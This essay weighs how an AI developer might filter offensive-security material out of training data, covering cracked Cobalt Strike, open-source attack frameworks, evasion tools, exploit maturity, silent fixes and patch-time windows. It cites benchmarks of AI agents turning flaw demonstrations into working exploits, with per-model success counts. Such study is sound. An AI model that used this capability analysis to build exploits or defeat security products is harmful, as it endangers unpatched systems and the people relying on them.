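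Those figures do show that Cobalt Strike is still common. It accounted for more than half of the servers detected for offensive security tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024, according to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026). The company attributes the lower share partly to slightly fewer Cobalt Strike detections and partly to its tracking of more tools. In the first half of 2026, Cobalt Strike was still among the ten malware families that people most often submitted for analysis (Recorded Future, 2026).

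### Why a content filter can't recognise piracy

A licence is an agreement between Fortra and a customer, so the same program can be lawful on a tester's laptop and pirated on a criminal's server. Cracking changes the licence check and almost nothing else, so a classifier that learned to recognise cracked copies from their content would also flag licensed ones.

Google avoided this problem in November 2022 by releasing 165 detection rules that covered only outdated versions of Cobalt Strike. Leaked and cracked copies are typically one release behind the commercial product, according to IT World Canada's *YARA rules released to detect threat actors’ use of Cobalt Strike*. Paying customers had usually upgraded, so an old version on a company's network was suspicious.

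Treating older versions of Cobalt Strike as pirated fails for a training corpus, which accumulates over many years. A tester's tutorial on version 4.7 may have been written when 4.7 was the newest version. Fortra released 4.13 in June 2026, so a filter with this rule would delete most of what lawful users have ever written about the product.

Matching files works a little better. Fortra (2026) publishes hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, for its licensed releases. If a file is labeled version 4.12 but its hash isn't on the list, someone has probably altered it. But an unaltered file leaked by a customer will also match, so the developer would learn that the file is genuine, but not whether the person who posted it had a right to it.

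A list of known cracked files would have to be long, because Google's 34 releases came in 275 different program files and changing a single byte produces a new hash. Most of this effort would be wasted, because the files are compiled programs, not text.

Filtering by source takes less work. Fortra already asks social media and file-sharing sites to remove cracked copies, so it must know many of the addresses, and a developer could ask for them and exclude those pages. The filter wouldn't deprive testers of anything, but it would also remove very little that a model could learn from, because a page offering a download needn't explain how the program works. A model could learn more from leaked source code. Recorded Future lists the code's availability among the reasons for Cobalt Strike's continued use, and a developer could filter out exact copies, as with Babuk's code.

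Most of the text that teaches people to use Cobalt Strike is lawful. The National Crime Agency says criminals need little skill or money to use it, partly because legal versions come with training guides and videos. To keep that knowledge out of a model, a developer would have to remove a commercial product's instructions and penetration testers' tutorials. It would be hard to do this without also removing pages such as MITRE's *Cobalt Strike*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that lists what the program can do so that defenders know what to look for.

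A model trained on guides to these tools could teach a criminal to use a pirated copy, but the added risk is probably small because the criminal could get much the same help by giving the guides to a model that hadn't been trained on them. The added risk would be larger with a beginner who didn't know what to ask for.

### Have attackers moved to open-source frameworks?

Piracy isn't an issue for open-source frameworks such as Metasploit and Sliver, because their licences let anyone copy and change them. Their source code is in public repositories, so a large training corpus of code probably contains more of it than of Cobalt Strike's. Recorded Future reports that most of the twenty offensive tools it detects most often are at least partly open source, and believes that people have used most of the tools it tracks both lawfully and maliciously.

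Criminals can switch to these frameworks when cracked copies become harder to get. The table compares Recorded Future's data with data from the *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) by Bridewell, a security consultancy that runs its own search for such servers.

| Framework | Type | Bridewell, 2024 | Bridewell, 2025 | Recorded Future, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | Commercial | 42% | 38.4% | More than half |
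| Sliver | Open source | About 15% | 23.2% | Less than Metasploit |
| Metasploit | Open source | No figure | 11.0% | More than 10% |
| Brute Ratel | Commercial | 4% | 3.1% | No figure |

Criminals probably haven't moved from Cobalt Strike to Sliver in large numbers, even though Sliver's share of framework servers has grown. Bridewell counted more than 15,000 framework servers in 2024, and Sliver's 15% share was roughly 2,250 of them. In 2025 it counted 2,381 Sliver servers out of 10,272, so Sliver's share grew mainly because the total shrank. If thousands of criminals had replaced Cobalt Strike with Sliver, the number of Sliver servers should have risen much more.

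The fall in Cobalt Strike servers is uncertain too. Bridewell reports 3,944 for 2025, down from more than 6,000, but elsewhere in the same report it gives more than 6,000 for 2025. Recorded Future warns that its yearly figures are hard to compare because it keeps adding detections. The two companies also disagree on whether Sliver or Metasploit is more common.

Attackers were using open-source tools well before the court order. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that in 2020 Recorded Future found 1,441 control servers for Cobalt Strike and 1,122 for Metasploit. Criminals have since adopted newer frameworks such as AdaptixC2. From October to December 2025, Bridewell detected more servers for AdaptixC2 than for Brute Ratel, and saw the ransomware gangs Akira and Fog using AdaptixC2. So criminals have alternatives to a cracked copy, whether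 or not the campaign made them switch.

Filtering out Cobalt Strike material while keeping Sliver would therefore do little to hinder attackers. A developer could easily remove the open-source frameworks too, by excluding their repositories by name. But criminals could still download the frameworks, and the model would be less able to help the many testers who use them write an extension, or to explain to an analyst what a captured agent was doing.

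A framework's owner can also withdraw it. CyberStrikeAI, an open-source toolset that uses AI to run penetration tests, appeared on GitHub in late 2025. ThreatBook, a security company that had acquired it in September 2026, took it down on 26 November because attackers were using it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework*. A closed version remains available to verified companies. Training data collected while the toolset was public may still contain its code, and an AI developer could respect the withdrawal by deleting it.

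The gain would be modest. Forks of the code may survive under different names. The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation counted about 4,200 servers running such AI tools that month, and CyberStrikeAI accounted for only 6% of them, while another tool, ARTEX, accounted for 87%. Shadowserver couldn't tell which servers belonged to lawful testers.

### Tools that evade detection

Some evasion tools disguise a program so that security products don't recognise it, and others interfere with the products. Testing companies sell these tools, independent researchers publish them as open source, and criminals make their own. Bridewell reports that ransomware groups continued to adopt tools built to disable the security software on victims' computers in 2025.

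The same features appear in ordinary frameworks. Cobalt Strike lets users change how its network traffic looks, and people share ready-made settings for this. Recorded Future found that about half of the Cobalt Strike servers with such settings used variations of the same disguise. Many users evidently prefer an existing disguise to inventing their own, and defenders can study the popular ones too.

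Detection engineers, who write the rules that trigger alarms in security products, need evasion tools for their work. An engineer runs one in an isolated laboratory against her own company's product. If the product misses the program that the tool disguised, she looks for something the disguise didn't change, writes a rule for it and runs the tool again. Without this testing, she might learn about the gap only after an attack on a customer. A model that understood the tool could explain why a rule failed and suggest variations to test.

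The case for filtering detection-evading tools is stronger than the case for filtering Cobalt Strike itself. An evasion method becomes less useful once security companies learn to recognise it, so attackers keep needing new ones. Old tools in the training data would become less useful in the same way, but the general skill of altering a program until security software no longer detects it would not. Attackers can do this repeatedly on their own computers, and a model that is good at it would save them time on every attempt. It is unknown how much of that skill a model would learn from evasion tools and how much from general programming.

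The material is hard to identify, however. Software companies disguise their code to prevent copying, and Fortra keeps changing Cobalt Strike to defeat the people who crack it. A classifier trained on evasion tools would probably also flag copy protection and articles that explain how to detect new tools. A developer could more safely remove a short list of finished tools that disable security products and that investigators have tied to criminal groups. Testers would lose little, because many published analyses describe what such tools do.

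Google's detection rules are another way to make a criminal's tool less useful. The team analysed every cracked version of Cobalt Strike it could find, wrote patterns that match their components, and published the rules for any security company to use. Criminals can read the rules too, and ThreatDown notes that some sophisticated groups, such as the one behind the Trickbot malware, build their own modified versions. But many users of cracked copies lack the skill to do that. The rules also add to the public text from which a model can learn to help defenders. A developer who filters Cobalt Strike's leaked code should exempt the rules, because they may contain fragments of the program and be removed by mistake.

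## Where does a demonstration of a flaw end and a usable exploit begin?

Intruders use Cobalt Strike to control computers they have already taken over. They often take over the first one with an exploit, and the web contains exploits at every stage of completion. The narrow filter would remove weaponized exploit chains and keep most proofs of concept, so a developer has to decide how complete an exploit must be before the filter removes it.

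### What each step adds

A crash report for the booking program records that a name of 5,000 characters stops the program. The report shows that the code contains a mistake, but not that an attacker could use it, and many crashes can't be exploited.

A proof of concept shows that the mistake matters for security. The researcher might show that part of her long name ends up in the memory that determines what the program does next. Her demonstration only has to work on her own computer, with the version she tested, and she may have switched off protections that would have blocked it.

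A reliable exploit has to work on other people's computers. The clinics run several versions of the program, and each lays out memory differently. Modern operating systems also load programs at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker can't know in advance where anything is. The exploit has to handle all this without crashing the program, because a crash might alert the clinic.

A weaponized chain adds the rest of the attack. If the booking program has few rights on the server, the criminal needs a second exploit to gain full control. He also needs a way to deliver the exploits to many clinics, and something to install once he is inside.

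*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides this path into 16 finer stages for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The stages form five tiers, in which an attacker runs the faulty code, triggers the flaw, gains some control of memory inside V8's sandbox (an enclosure meant to contain the damage), gains access to memory outside it, and finally runs code of their choice. The last tiers take most of the work. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had not been released to the public, had up to 300 turns per attempt. When it succeeded, it controlled memory inside the sandbox by about turn 60 and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200.

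### Four scales for grading exploits

| Scale | What it grades | Meaning of a high grade |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS version 4, exploit maturity | A vulnerability | Attackers have used it, or tools for attacking it exist |
| Metasploit rank | One exploit program | It works without crashing the target |
| EPSS | A vulnerability | Attackers will probably use it within 30 days |
| CISA's catalogue | A vulnerability | Attackers have used it or tried to |

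The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating the severity of flaws, has an exploit maturity metric with the values Unreported, Proof-of-Concept and Attacked, plus Not Defined for flaws with too little information. According to CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, a flaw is Unreported only if there is no known public demonstration code, no reported attack and no public tool that makes attacks easier. VulnCheck's *Understanding Exploit Maturity* says that Attacked also covers flaws for which attack tools exist, such as kits on sale to criminals.

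The reasoning behind the metric resembles the test of added hazard. According to the specification, quoted in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, easy-to-use exploit code increases the number of potential attackers by including unskilled ones. But Vulners' *Navigating CVSS v4.0* reports that version 4 dropped an older value, Functional. That value marked exploits that work in most situations, which is the distinction a narrow filter needs. Without it, a script that merely crashes the booking program may get the same grade as a dependable exploit that nobody has used.

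Metasploit, an open-source framework, gives each exploit program one of seven ranks. Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 3.3.3 Exploit Rankings* (2009) says the rank shows how reliable an exploit is and how likely it is to harm the target system. "Excellent" exploits never crash the service they attack, "Low" ones succeed less than half the time on common platforms, and most "Manual" ones succeed 15% of the time or less. The middle ranks depend largely on how well an exploit handles different versions.

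These ranks cover reliability and range of versions, but only for programs in Metasploit's own collection. They are also a poor guide to how much work an exploit took, since a two-line exploit can outrank one that took months. The top rank typically goes to exploits for simple flaws, such as one that lets a visitor pass a command straight to the server, and almost never to exploits for memory errors like the one in the booking program.

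The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. SANS Internet Storm Center describes an EPSS model with about 1,400 inputs from exploit databases, collections of proofs of concept and other sources. The version released in June 2026 scores more than 318,000 CVEs, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities if the flaw has a CVE identifier and a clear remedy, and there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts failed attempts as evidence, including attacks on decoy systems, but not proofs of concept or security research. The criteria don't include how easy the flaw is to exploit.

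EPSS and the catalogue describe what attackers do with a flaw, so neither can grade a document about it. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, gathered 470,921 public demonstrations and their reports and matched them to 49,667 flaws. Of these flaws, 48% had more than one demonstration and 307 had more than ten. If one demonstration of a flaw is a complete exploit and the others only crash the program, they all share the same EPSS score. The score also rises when attackers become interested in the flaw, even though the documents haven't changed. Only 18.5% of the reports gave a CVE, so a filter couldn't look up the others in EPSS or the catalogue.

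The catalogue does help show how much a broad filter would remove unnecessarily. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive to federal agencies, says attackers have used less than 4% of known vulnerabilities. Dang and colleagues found public demonstrations for 21.1%. If both figures hold for the same flaws, roughly four in five flaws with a public demonstration have never been used in an attack.

### Predicting a working exploit from text and code

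In *Expected Exploitability* (2021), Suciu, Nelson and colleagues trained a classifier on public writing about 103,137 vulnerabilities to predict which will get a functional exploit, meaning one that achieves the full effect the flaw allows. They extracted the demonstration code's length, structure, function calls and variable names. A variable called "shellcode", for example, suggests that the programmer has already made considerable progress toward a working exploit.

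They retrained the classifier every six months on older flaws and tested it on ones disclosed later. Thirty days after disclosure, 86% of the flaws it flagged had functional exploits, at a setting that caught 60% of all such flaws. The next-best method, which relied partly on Twitter posts, had 49% precision. Demonstration code alone gave 93% precision at a setting that caught half of the exploited flaws, but precision fell sharply at settings that caught more. The researchers attribute much of this fall to protections that stop even a sophisticated demonstration from doing more than crashing its target.

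A developer couldn't expect such accuracy when filtering documents. About 31% of the flaws in the study had functional exploits, so the classifier must have wrongly flagged about 4% of the rest. If only 1% of security documents were finished exploits, only about 12% of the documents flagged by a filter with the same error rates would be finished exploits. The data also included finished exploits from Metasploit, which are written in Ruby. Of the flaws with Ruby code, 92% had a functional exploit, compared with 30% of those with code in C, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise Metasploit. Suciu and colleagues say they did not try to judge how close a given exploit is to working.

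The newest version of EPSS includes a separate classifier that finds and categorises published exploit code, which is closer to what a filter needs. But Empirical Security, which makes EPSS, reports accuracy only for how well the whole system ranks flaws. By its own figures, the new version scored 0.633 and the previous one 0.514, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1.

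Reading a document may not be enough to tell whether the demonstration in it works. Eight participants in the study by Dang and colleagues tried to reproduce 150 flaws from public reports and succeeded directly with only 42 (28%). The reports often left out the test environment or the steps that trigger the flaw. The researchers raised the share to 78.7% by combining several reports and asking a language model to fill gaps and diagnose errors. Running a demonstration can also mislead. *PoC-Gym* (2026) had language models write exploits for 20 flaws in Java programs. Many of the exploits seemed to succeed, but a record of which code had run was needed to identify the false successes, some of which only simulated the flaw.

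### Fake and malicious demonstrations

*How security professionals are being attacked* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2022) studied demonstrations on GitHub, the largest host of public code. According to Security Affairs, it distinguishes fake demonstrations, which don't do what they promise, from malicious ones, which attack the person who runs them, for example by stealing data. Of 47,313 repositories, 4,893 (10.3%) showed signs of malicious intent, according to Information Security Buzz's *Thousands of Fake PoC Exploits in GitHub Repositories Deliver Malware*. That count leaves out fakes and pranks, so the share of worthless demonstrations must be higher. However, some of the 4,893 may be harmless, since signs of malicious intent don't prove it.

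HKCERT's *Thousands of GitHub Repositories Deliver Fake PoC Exploits with Malware* reports that the researchers also examined 6,160 compiled programs from these repositories and found 2,164 malicious samples. The victims would usually be testers and students. A model learns nothing useful about the flaw from a fake demonstration, and it learns mainly about malware from a malicious one. Removing both kinds would deprive defenders of almost nothing and might make a model less likely to repeat a script with hidden malware. It would not remove usable exploits, though. A developer who counts every demonstration on GitHub as a hazard overestimates how many usable exploits are there.

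### Two cases on the boundary

Researchers often prove that they control a computer by making it open the calculator. Suppose the researcher's demonstration reliably makes the booking program do this. Nearly all the difficult work is then done, and a criminal would only have to replace the calculator with ransomware. But the narrow filter's definition would keep the demonstration in the training data, because it is a single exploit with a harmless result.

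Keeping the document is the right decision, although it is dangerous. The criminal can download it and make the change himself, so training a model on it adds little hazard unless the model helps with something harder, such as adapting the demonstration to another version of the software. Defenders would miss it; Dang and colleagues list several uses for demonstrations, including confirming that a scanner's warning is real, locating the faulty code and checking that a patch works. For the simple flaws that Metasploit ranks as "Excellent", the demonstration and the exploit may be the same line of text, and filtering out such lines would remove much ordinary teaching about web security.

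Now suppose a lecturer publishes a complete exploit chain against the booking program three years after the fix, with forty pages of explanation for a course on designing protections. The chain fits the definition of what the filter should remove, but it threatens only clinics that still haven't installed the fix. A model could still learn from it how to get past protections that remain in use, though it could probably learn the same from the lecturer's slides, which the filter would keep. Removing the chain would also hurt defence, because engineers who design new protections have to know how the old ones failed.

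A filter would also struggle to recognise this chain as teaching material. *Unveiling A Hidden Risk* (2024) examines GitHub repositories that are labelled "for educational purposes only" but contain malicious code, and finds more of them every year. The catalogue doesn't help, because a flaw that attackers once used can stay listed long after most systems are patched. The publication date is a better guide than the label or the catalogue, though filtering by date has its own problems.

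### How well AI agents turn demonstrations into exploits

A filter that keeps demonstrations of flaws but removes exploit chains achieves less if an AI agent can turn a demonstration into a usable exploit by itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of disclosed flaws, while GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial scanners exploited none. Those flaws were probably fairly easy, because much stronger models have since scored far lower on harder targets.

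*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Each agent got the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It had two hours to run unauthorized code and retrieve a hidden flag as proof. An AI judge then checked that it had used the intended flaw. The tests first ran with standard protections, such as randomized memory addresses, switched off, and then repeated the successful cases with them on.

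| Model | Successes without protections | The same cases with protections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

With protections on, even the strongest model exploited only 5% of the 898 flaws. This figure probably understates what the agents could do, since each had one attempt per flaw and some flaws may be impossible to exploit. In a test with a longer, six-hour limit, Mythos Preview was still exploiting more flaws well after the first two hours.

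A demonstration's appearance can reveal little about whether it can be turned into an exploit. One five-line demonstration crashed only a debugging version of V8 and produced an ordinary error message in the released version. A person grading documents would surely have put it at the harmless end of any scale. Yet with protections turned off, GPT-5.4 worked out what caused the error, found a different way to trigger it that exposed memory, and eventually ran its own code. It failed when the researchers turned the protections back on.

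Agents didn't always need the demonstration. GPT-5.5 retrieved the flag 210 times, but 90 of those times it used a flaw other than the one described. Usually an agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby, and occasionally it judged the given flaw hopeless and searched for another. Wang and colleagues add that agents may already know about flaws in older versions of software. Some of that knowledge would come from CVE entries and patches, which the narrow filter keeps.

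Lee and Brumley gave nine models less help and a harder task. For each of 41 flaws in V8, the models got the patch but no demonstration, and all the normal protections were on. The models nearly always reached the faulty code, and most could trigger a good share of the flaws. In the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control inside the sandbox on 16 flaws, the most of any publicly available model, but never got outside it. GPT-5.5 was the only public model to run its own code, which it did on one flaw and only when using OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws, at an average cost of about $204 per attempt.

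In May 2026, turning a demonstration into an exploit was still difficult for publicly available models when the software was well protected, but much less so for the strongest model. Newer models are probably better at this step. GPT-5.5 already had more than twice as many successes as GPT-5.4 in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

Open-weight models, which most need a training-data filter, are a little further behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had no successes with protections on, and Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3 never ran its own code in the British and American institutes' V8 test. A complete exploit chain in the training data might therefore teach an open-weight model something it couldn't yet work out. A company that runs its model as a service can also use safety filters while the model is running. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit, and in 88.2% of cases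 the filters stopped it before its first action.

An exploit chain may not teach the model much more than the remaining text would. Some of the agents that beat the protections used known techniques, several of which appear in published research that a narrow filter would keep. Removing the chains would take away worked examples but leave the explanations, which may be enough for a capable model. Whether general coding skill would fill any remaining gap is a wider dispute.

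### What a filter can do at this boundary

Weaponized chains are harder to identify than leaked malware, because a chain differs from a demonstration in how the code behaves on real machines. A developer could still compile a short list of complete exploits that investigators have recovered from criminals' attack kits, and remove matching copies from the training data. Testers would lose little, since published analyses of the kits would remain. Recall would be low, because the list would miss unrecovered chains and most rewritten versions of the recovered ones.

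A classifier that tried to catch every chain would delete many demonstrations and some of the best teaching material. That might be worth it for an open-weight model if removing the chains kept it from crossing the barrier. A developer could test this by repeating the experiment proposed for leaked malware, training two small models, one of them without the chains, and comparing their scores on each of Lee and Brumley's tiers. If scores fell only on the upper tiers, the filter would be hindering attackers without removing the ability to trigger a flaw, which defenders use to check a patch. If scores fell on every tier, the filter would have removed general knowledge of how programs fail. Small models might never reach the upper tiers, though, so the comparison may need a model nearly as strong as Kimi K3, which few developers could afford to train twice.

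## Should vulnerability details be withheld until systems are patched?

The lecturer's exploit chain against the booking program threatened few clinics because most had installed the fix years earlier. The age of a flaw can matter as much as the completeness of an exploit, so a developer might filter by age instead of completeness.

A security flaw goes through three periods. Before disclosure, few people know about it and users have had no warning. During the patch gap, anyone can read about it but many systems are still vulnerable. In the long tail, which can last for years, the remaining systems stay unpatched. In *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), the security company Qualys measured exposure in each period for Follina, a 2022 flaw that let attackers run code through a crafted Word document. The average organisation in its data had about 400 vulnerable computers. Qualys calculated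 exposure by multiplying the number of unpatched computers by the days they stayed unpatched, and put 36% of it before disclosure, 19% in the next 23 days and 44% after that.

The attackers using Follina also changed over time. Groups linked to China used it before disclosure, Russian military intelligence used it soon afterwards, and ransomware gangs adopted it later. Withholding material from a model would be most likely to hinder the latecomers, who depend on what others have published.

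### How a fix becomes public before the announcement

Open-source programmers work in public repositories, where anyone can see a commit (a recorded change to the code) as soon as a maintainer adds it, and can often read the discussion that led to it. Maintainers who repair a security flaw therefore publish the repair before most users can install it. Some leave the word "security" out of the description to avoid alerting attackers, and some never announce the flaw. Researchers call these repairs silent fixes.

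Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging software Log4j, became public in this way in 2021. Thousands of other products included Log4j, and an attacker could take over a system by getting it to log a specially written message. The Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government panel, gives the dates in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An Alibaba engineer privately reports the flaw, with a proof of concept |
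| 29 November | Maintainers begin reviewing a fix in public |
| 5 December | They add the fix to the source code |
| 6 December | They post a trial version, without a security advisory |
| 9 December | A Chinese security company discusses the flaw on WeChat |
| 10 December | The maintainers release the update and the CVE |

The fix was visible for 11 days before the official announcement. The maintainers had considered keeping the flaw secret until everyone was ready, but judged this impractical because so many products used Log4j. The WeChat post analysed the trial version, so its writers may have found the flaw by reading the fix, although the Board could not confirm this.

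One company saw activity on 1 and 2 December that looked like someone testing the engineer's proof of concept. The Board found no other evidence of attacks before 9 December. Another company then saw a surge in scanning for vulnerable systems within two hours of publication, and by the fifth day the internet company Cloudflare was counting 400 attempted attacks per second. In this case the public fix seems to have done little damage by itself, but the disclosure set off a rush of attempted attacks.

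### Detecting silent fixes

*Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (2025) distinguishes finding the commit that fixed a given CVE from searching commits for security fixes without knowing which flaws to look for. A filter for undisclosed flaws would have to do the second, which is harder.

*Fixseeker* (2025) describes a detector that compares the code before and after each commit. It builds a graph of the program that shows which parts call each other, where data flows and which conditions control what runs. A security fix often consists of several small edits, so the detector looks for connections between them, and a neural network learns which patterns are typical of fixes. Because fixes are rare, the network could score well by labelling every commit as not a fix, so training penalises mistakes on fixes more heavily. For flaws in how programs handle memory, like the one in the booking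 program, the detector found more than 75% of the fixes.

False alarm rates for such detectors are harder to find. In *VFFINDER*, Nguyen, Vu and Vo (2023) tested a similar method on more than 36,000 commits from 507 projects and report precision 39–83% better than earlier methods. *Silent Vulnerability-fixing Commit Identification Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2023), another paper on VFFINDER, reports gains of 272–420%. Both are relative figures, so an 83% improvement could mean a rise in precision from 10% to 18% or from 50% to 92%, and only the second would be accurate enough for a filter.

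False alarms matter because security fixes are "a very small minority" of commits (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2023, *Multi-Granularity Detector for Vulnerability Fixes*). Suppose one million commits contain 1,000 silent fixes, and a detector finds 75% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other commits. It flags 750 fixes and 19,980 harmless commits, so only 3.6% of the flagged commits are silent fixes. Many of the harmless ones would be ordinary repairs, which are good examples of how to correct a program.

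These methods find real flaws. *Beyond a Single Commit* (2026) describes HARPOON, a system that can also reconstruct fixes spread over several commits. It identified 3,269 security patches in real projects, including 323 for serious flaws that the main public databases had missed.

### A filter's list of flaws

A developer who ran such a detector over a code corpus would have a list of suspected undisclosed flaws. In the example, about one in 28 flagged commits would be a silent fix, compared with one in a thousand commits overall. Although the detector would be a poor filter, it would be a good search tool for attackers. They could already run a published detector, but a finished list covering every major repository would save them a lot of work.

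The developer would therefore have to keep the list secret, which makes the censorship objection stronger.

Deleting the flagged commits would also hide very little. The corrected code would still be in the corpus, perhaps beside an older copy, and the repository would still be public. An attacker would gain more by giving the repository to a capable model than by asking a model to recall one commit among millions. The vulnerability may also be disclosed before the model is released. For example, a model trained on the Log4j fix in early December 2021 could hardly have been released before the announcement on 10 December.

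Defenders use the same detectors to warn people. Companies use tools to check the outside code in their products for versions with known flaws, and Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues explain that these tools need data on which commits fixed flaws. *From LLMs to Agents* (2025), which compares language models and agents at spotting security patches, gives the example of a May 2023 patch that most users did not install promptly because nobody had told them that it mattered. A developer who found such a fix would do more good by reporting it to the maintainers than by deleting it from the training data.

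The maintainers in Stanley's warning were discussing embargoed flaws in private conversations with AI services. A developer can keep these conversations out of its training data without a detector, by not training on customers' conversations or by letting maintainers opt out.

### How quickly attackers and defenders act

After disclosure, the value of withholding an exploit depends on how soon attackers use the flaw and how soon defenders fix it. Published figures for these times can be misleading because they use different start and end points.

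The most quoted measure of attackers' speed is Google's mean time to exploit, which was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates that it had fallen to −7 days by 2025, meaning that exploitation came, on average, a week before the patch.

The average covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, and a few early attacks can pull it down. If attackers exploited one flaw 60 days before its patch and four others 3, 5, 7 and 10 days after theirs, the mean would be −7 days even though four of the five were exploited after the patch. The average leaves out most flaws. Qualys counted 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025 and confirmed that 357 (0.74%) were remotely exploitable, had working demonstration code and had been used in real attacks.

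Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* uses a different measure, the time until a flaw enters CISA's catalogue. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The median and mean again differ because of a few extreme cases, this time flaws that entered the catalogue late.

Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), which reports on the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38%.

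Qualys, which supplied data for Verizon's study, gives a median of nine days, counted for each machine from the day a scan first detects the flaw. Both figures can be right, because an organisation with 400 vulnerable computers might fix half of them within nine days and need six weeks to reach the last one. Qualys' median also leaves out machines that nobody ever fixed. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attributes the recent slowdown to a 78% rise in a year in the number of cases to fix, with each fix taking as long as before.

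Qualys avoids the problem of missing machines by following every recorded case, fixed or not. The table shows the share still unpatched after CISA listed a flaw, for the year to October 2025. The last column gives the half-life implied by each pair of rows, which is the time needed to halve the number of unpatched machines at that rate.

| Days since listing | Still unpatched | Half-life since the previous row |
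|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68.1% | – |
| 28 | 35.0% | 22 days |
| 91 | 20.6% | 82 days |
| 182 | 13.4% | 147 days |
| 364 | 9.0% | 317 days |

Patching starts fast and then nearly stops. The 9% of cases still unpatched after a year amount to about 47 million. Qualys sells automated patching, so it benefits from the conclusion that people can't keep up, but the slowdown is clear in the counts. Its customers pay to have their systems scanned, so a dental clinic without a security team probably does worse.

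### A filter with a time window

The filter would remove exploits for flaws disclosed within *W* months of the training cutoff, the date of the model's newest training data. It would keep CVE entries, advisories, patches and all older exploits.

Let *h* be the half-life of unpatched systems in months, *a* the number of months from a flaw's disclosure to the cutoff, and *r* the number of months from the cutoff to the model's release. If the half-life is constant, the share of systems still unpatched at release is

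u = (1/2)^((a + r) / h).

Suppose the half-life is 6 months, the window is 12 months and the developer releases the model 6 months after the cutoff. The newest withheld flaws, disclosed at the cutoff, are 6 months old at release and unpatched on 50% of affected systems. The oldest are 18 months old, or three half-lives, and unpatched on 12.5%. If the same number of flaws are disclosed each month and each affects the same number of systems, unpatched systems at release divide as follows.

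| Flaws disclosed | Unpatched at release | Share of all unpatched systems | Exploits in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 100% to 50% | 50% | No, too recent |
| Up to 12 months before it | 50% to 12.5% | 37.5% | No, withheld |
| Earlier | Below 12.5% | 12.5% | Yes |

Without the filter, the model could have learned exploits for flaws that account for half of all unpatched systems. The filter reduces that share to an eighth, which is a good result for a simple rule.

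The window's edge is arbitrary, however. A flaw disclosed just outside it is also unpatched on 12.5% of systems at release, and its exploits stay in the data. Doubling the window to 24 months would lower that share to about 3%, but would remove roughly twice as many exploits. Systems also continue to be patched after release, so a year later even the newest withheld flaws would be unpatched on 12.5% of systems.

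The filter looks less useful on Qualys' data than under a constant half-life. Organisations had left 13.4% of cases unpatched six months after listing, compared with 50% under the constant half-life, and 9.0% after a year. On that curve, the newest withheld flaws would be only a little more exposed at release than flaws outside the window, because most patching happens in the first month, long before a model trained on the exploit could be released. The remaining cases are mostly in a long tail that no reasonable window would cover. The Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to survive for perhaps a decade or longer.

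Qualys measures patching times from the date CISA lists a flaw and includes only flaws that attackers have used, which organisations presumably hurry to fix. Other flaws may be patched more slowly, at a rate closer to the constant half-life, but fewer attackers use them.

### Adjusting the window

Some products take much longer to patch than others. Qualys found that organisations fixed software on laptops and similar machines within a median of 14 days, compared with 232 days for a flaw in Cisco IOS XE, which runs network equipment. A developer could set the window for each product by choosing the highest acceptable unpatched share at release, *u*, and solving the formula for *W*:

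W = h × log₂(1/u) − r.

Suppose the limit is 12.5%, which takes three half-lives to reach, and the model is released six months after the cutoff. The laptop flaw reaches the limit in 42 days, so it needs no window. The Cisco flaw takes 696 days, or about 23 months, so its window would be about 17 months. This would restrict the filter to equipment where withholding might help, though treating a median as a constant half-life understates the long tail. Shared components such as Log4j have no reliable half-life because nobody has a complete list of the products that contain them.

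A flaw's listing in CISA's catalogue could justify withholding its exploits for longer or not withholding them at all. A developer might keep withholding exploits for listed flaws whatever their age, since attackers are known to use those flaws. The catalogue had 1,517 entries in February 2026, compared with 315,354 published CVEs, so the extra work would be small. But entries stay listed for years, and this rule would remove the teaching material on EternalBlue that testers still need. The opposite rule would exempt listed flaws from the filter, because attackers already have exploits for them and defenders urgently need to check their fixes. The second rule probably does less harm, but it would stop withholding exploits for the flaws that attackers are using, which were the main reason for having a window.

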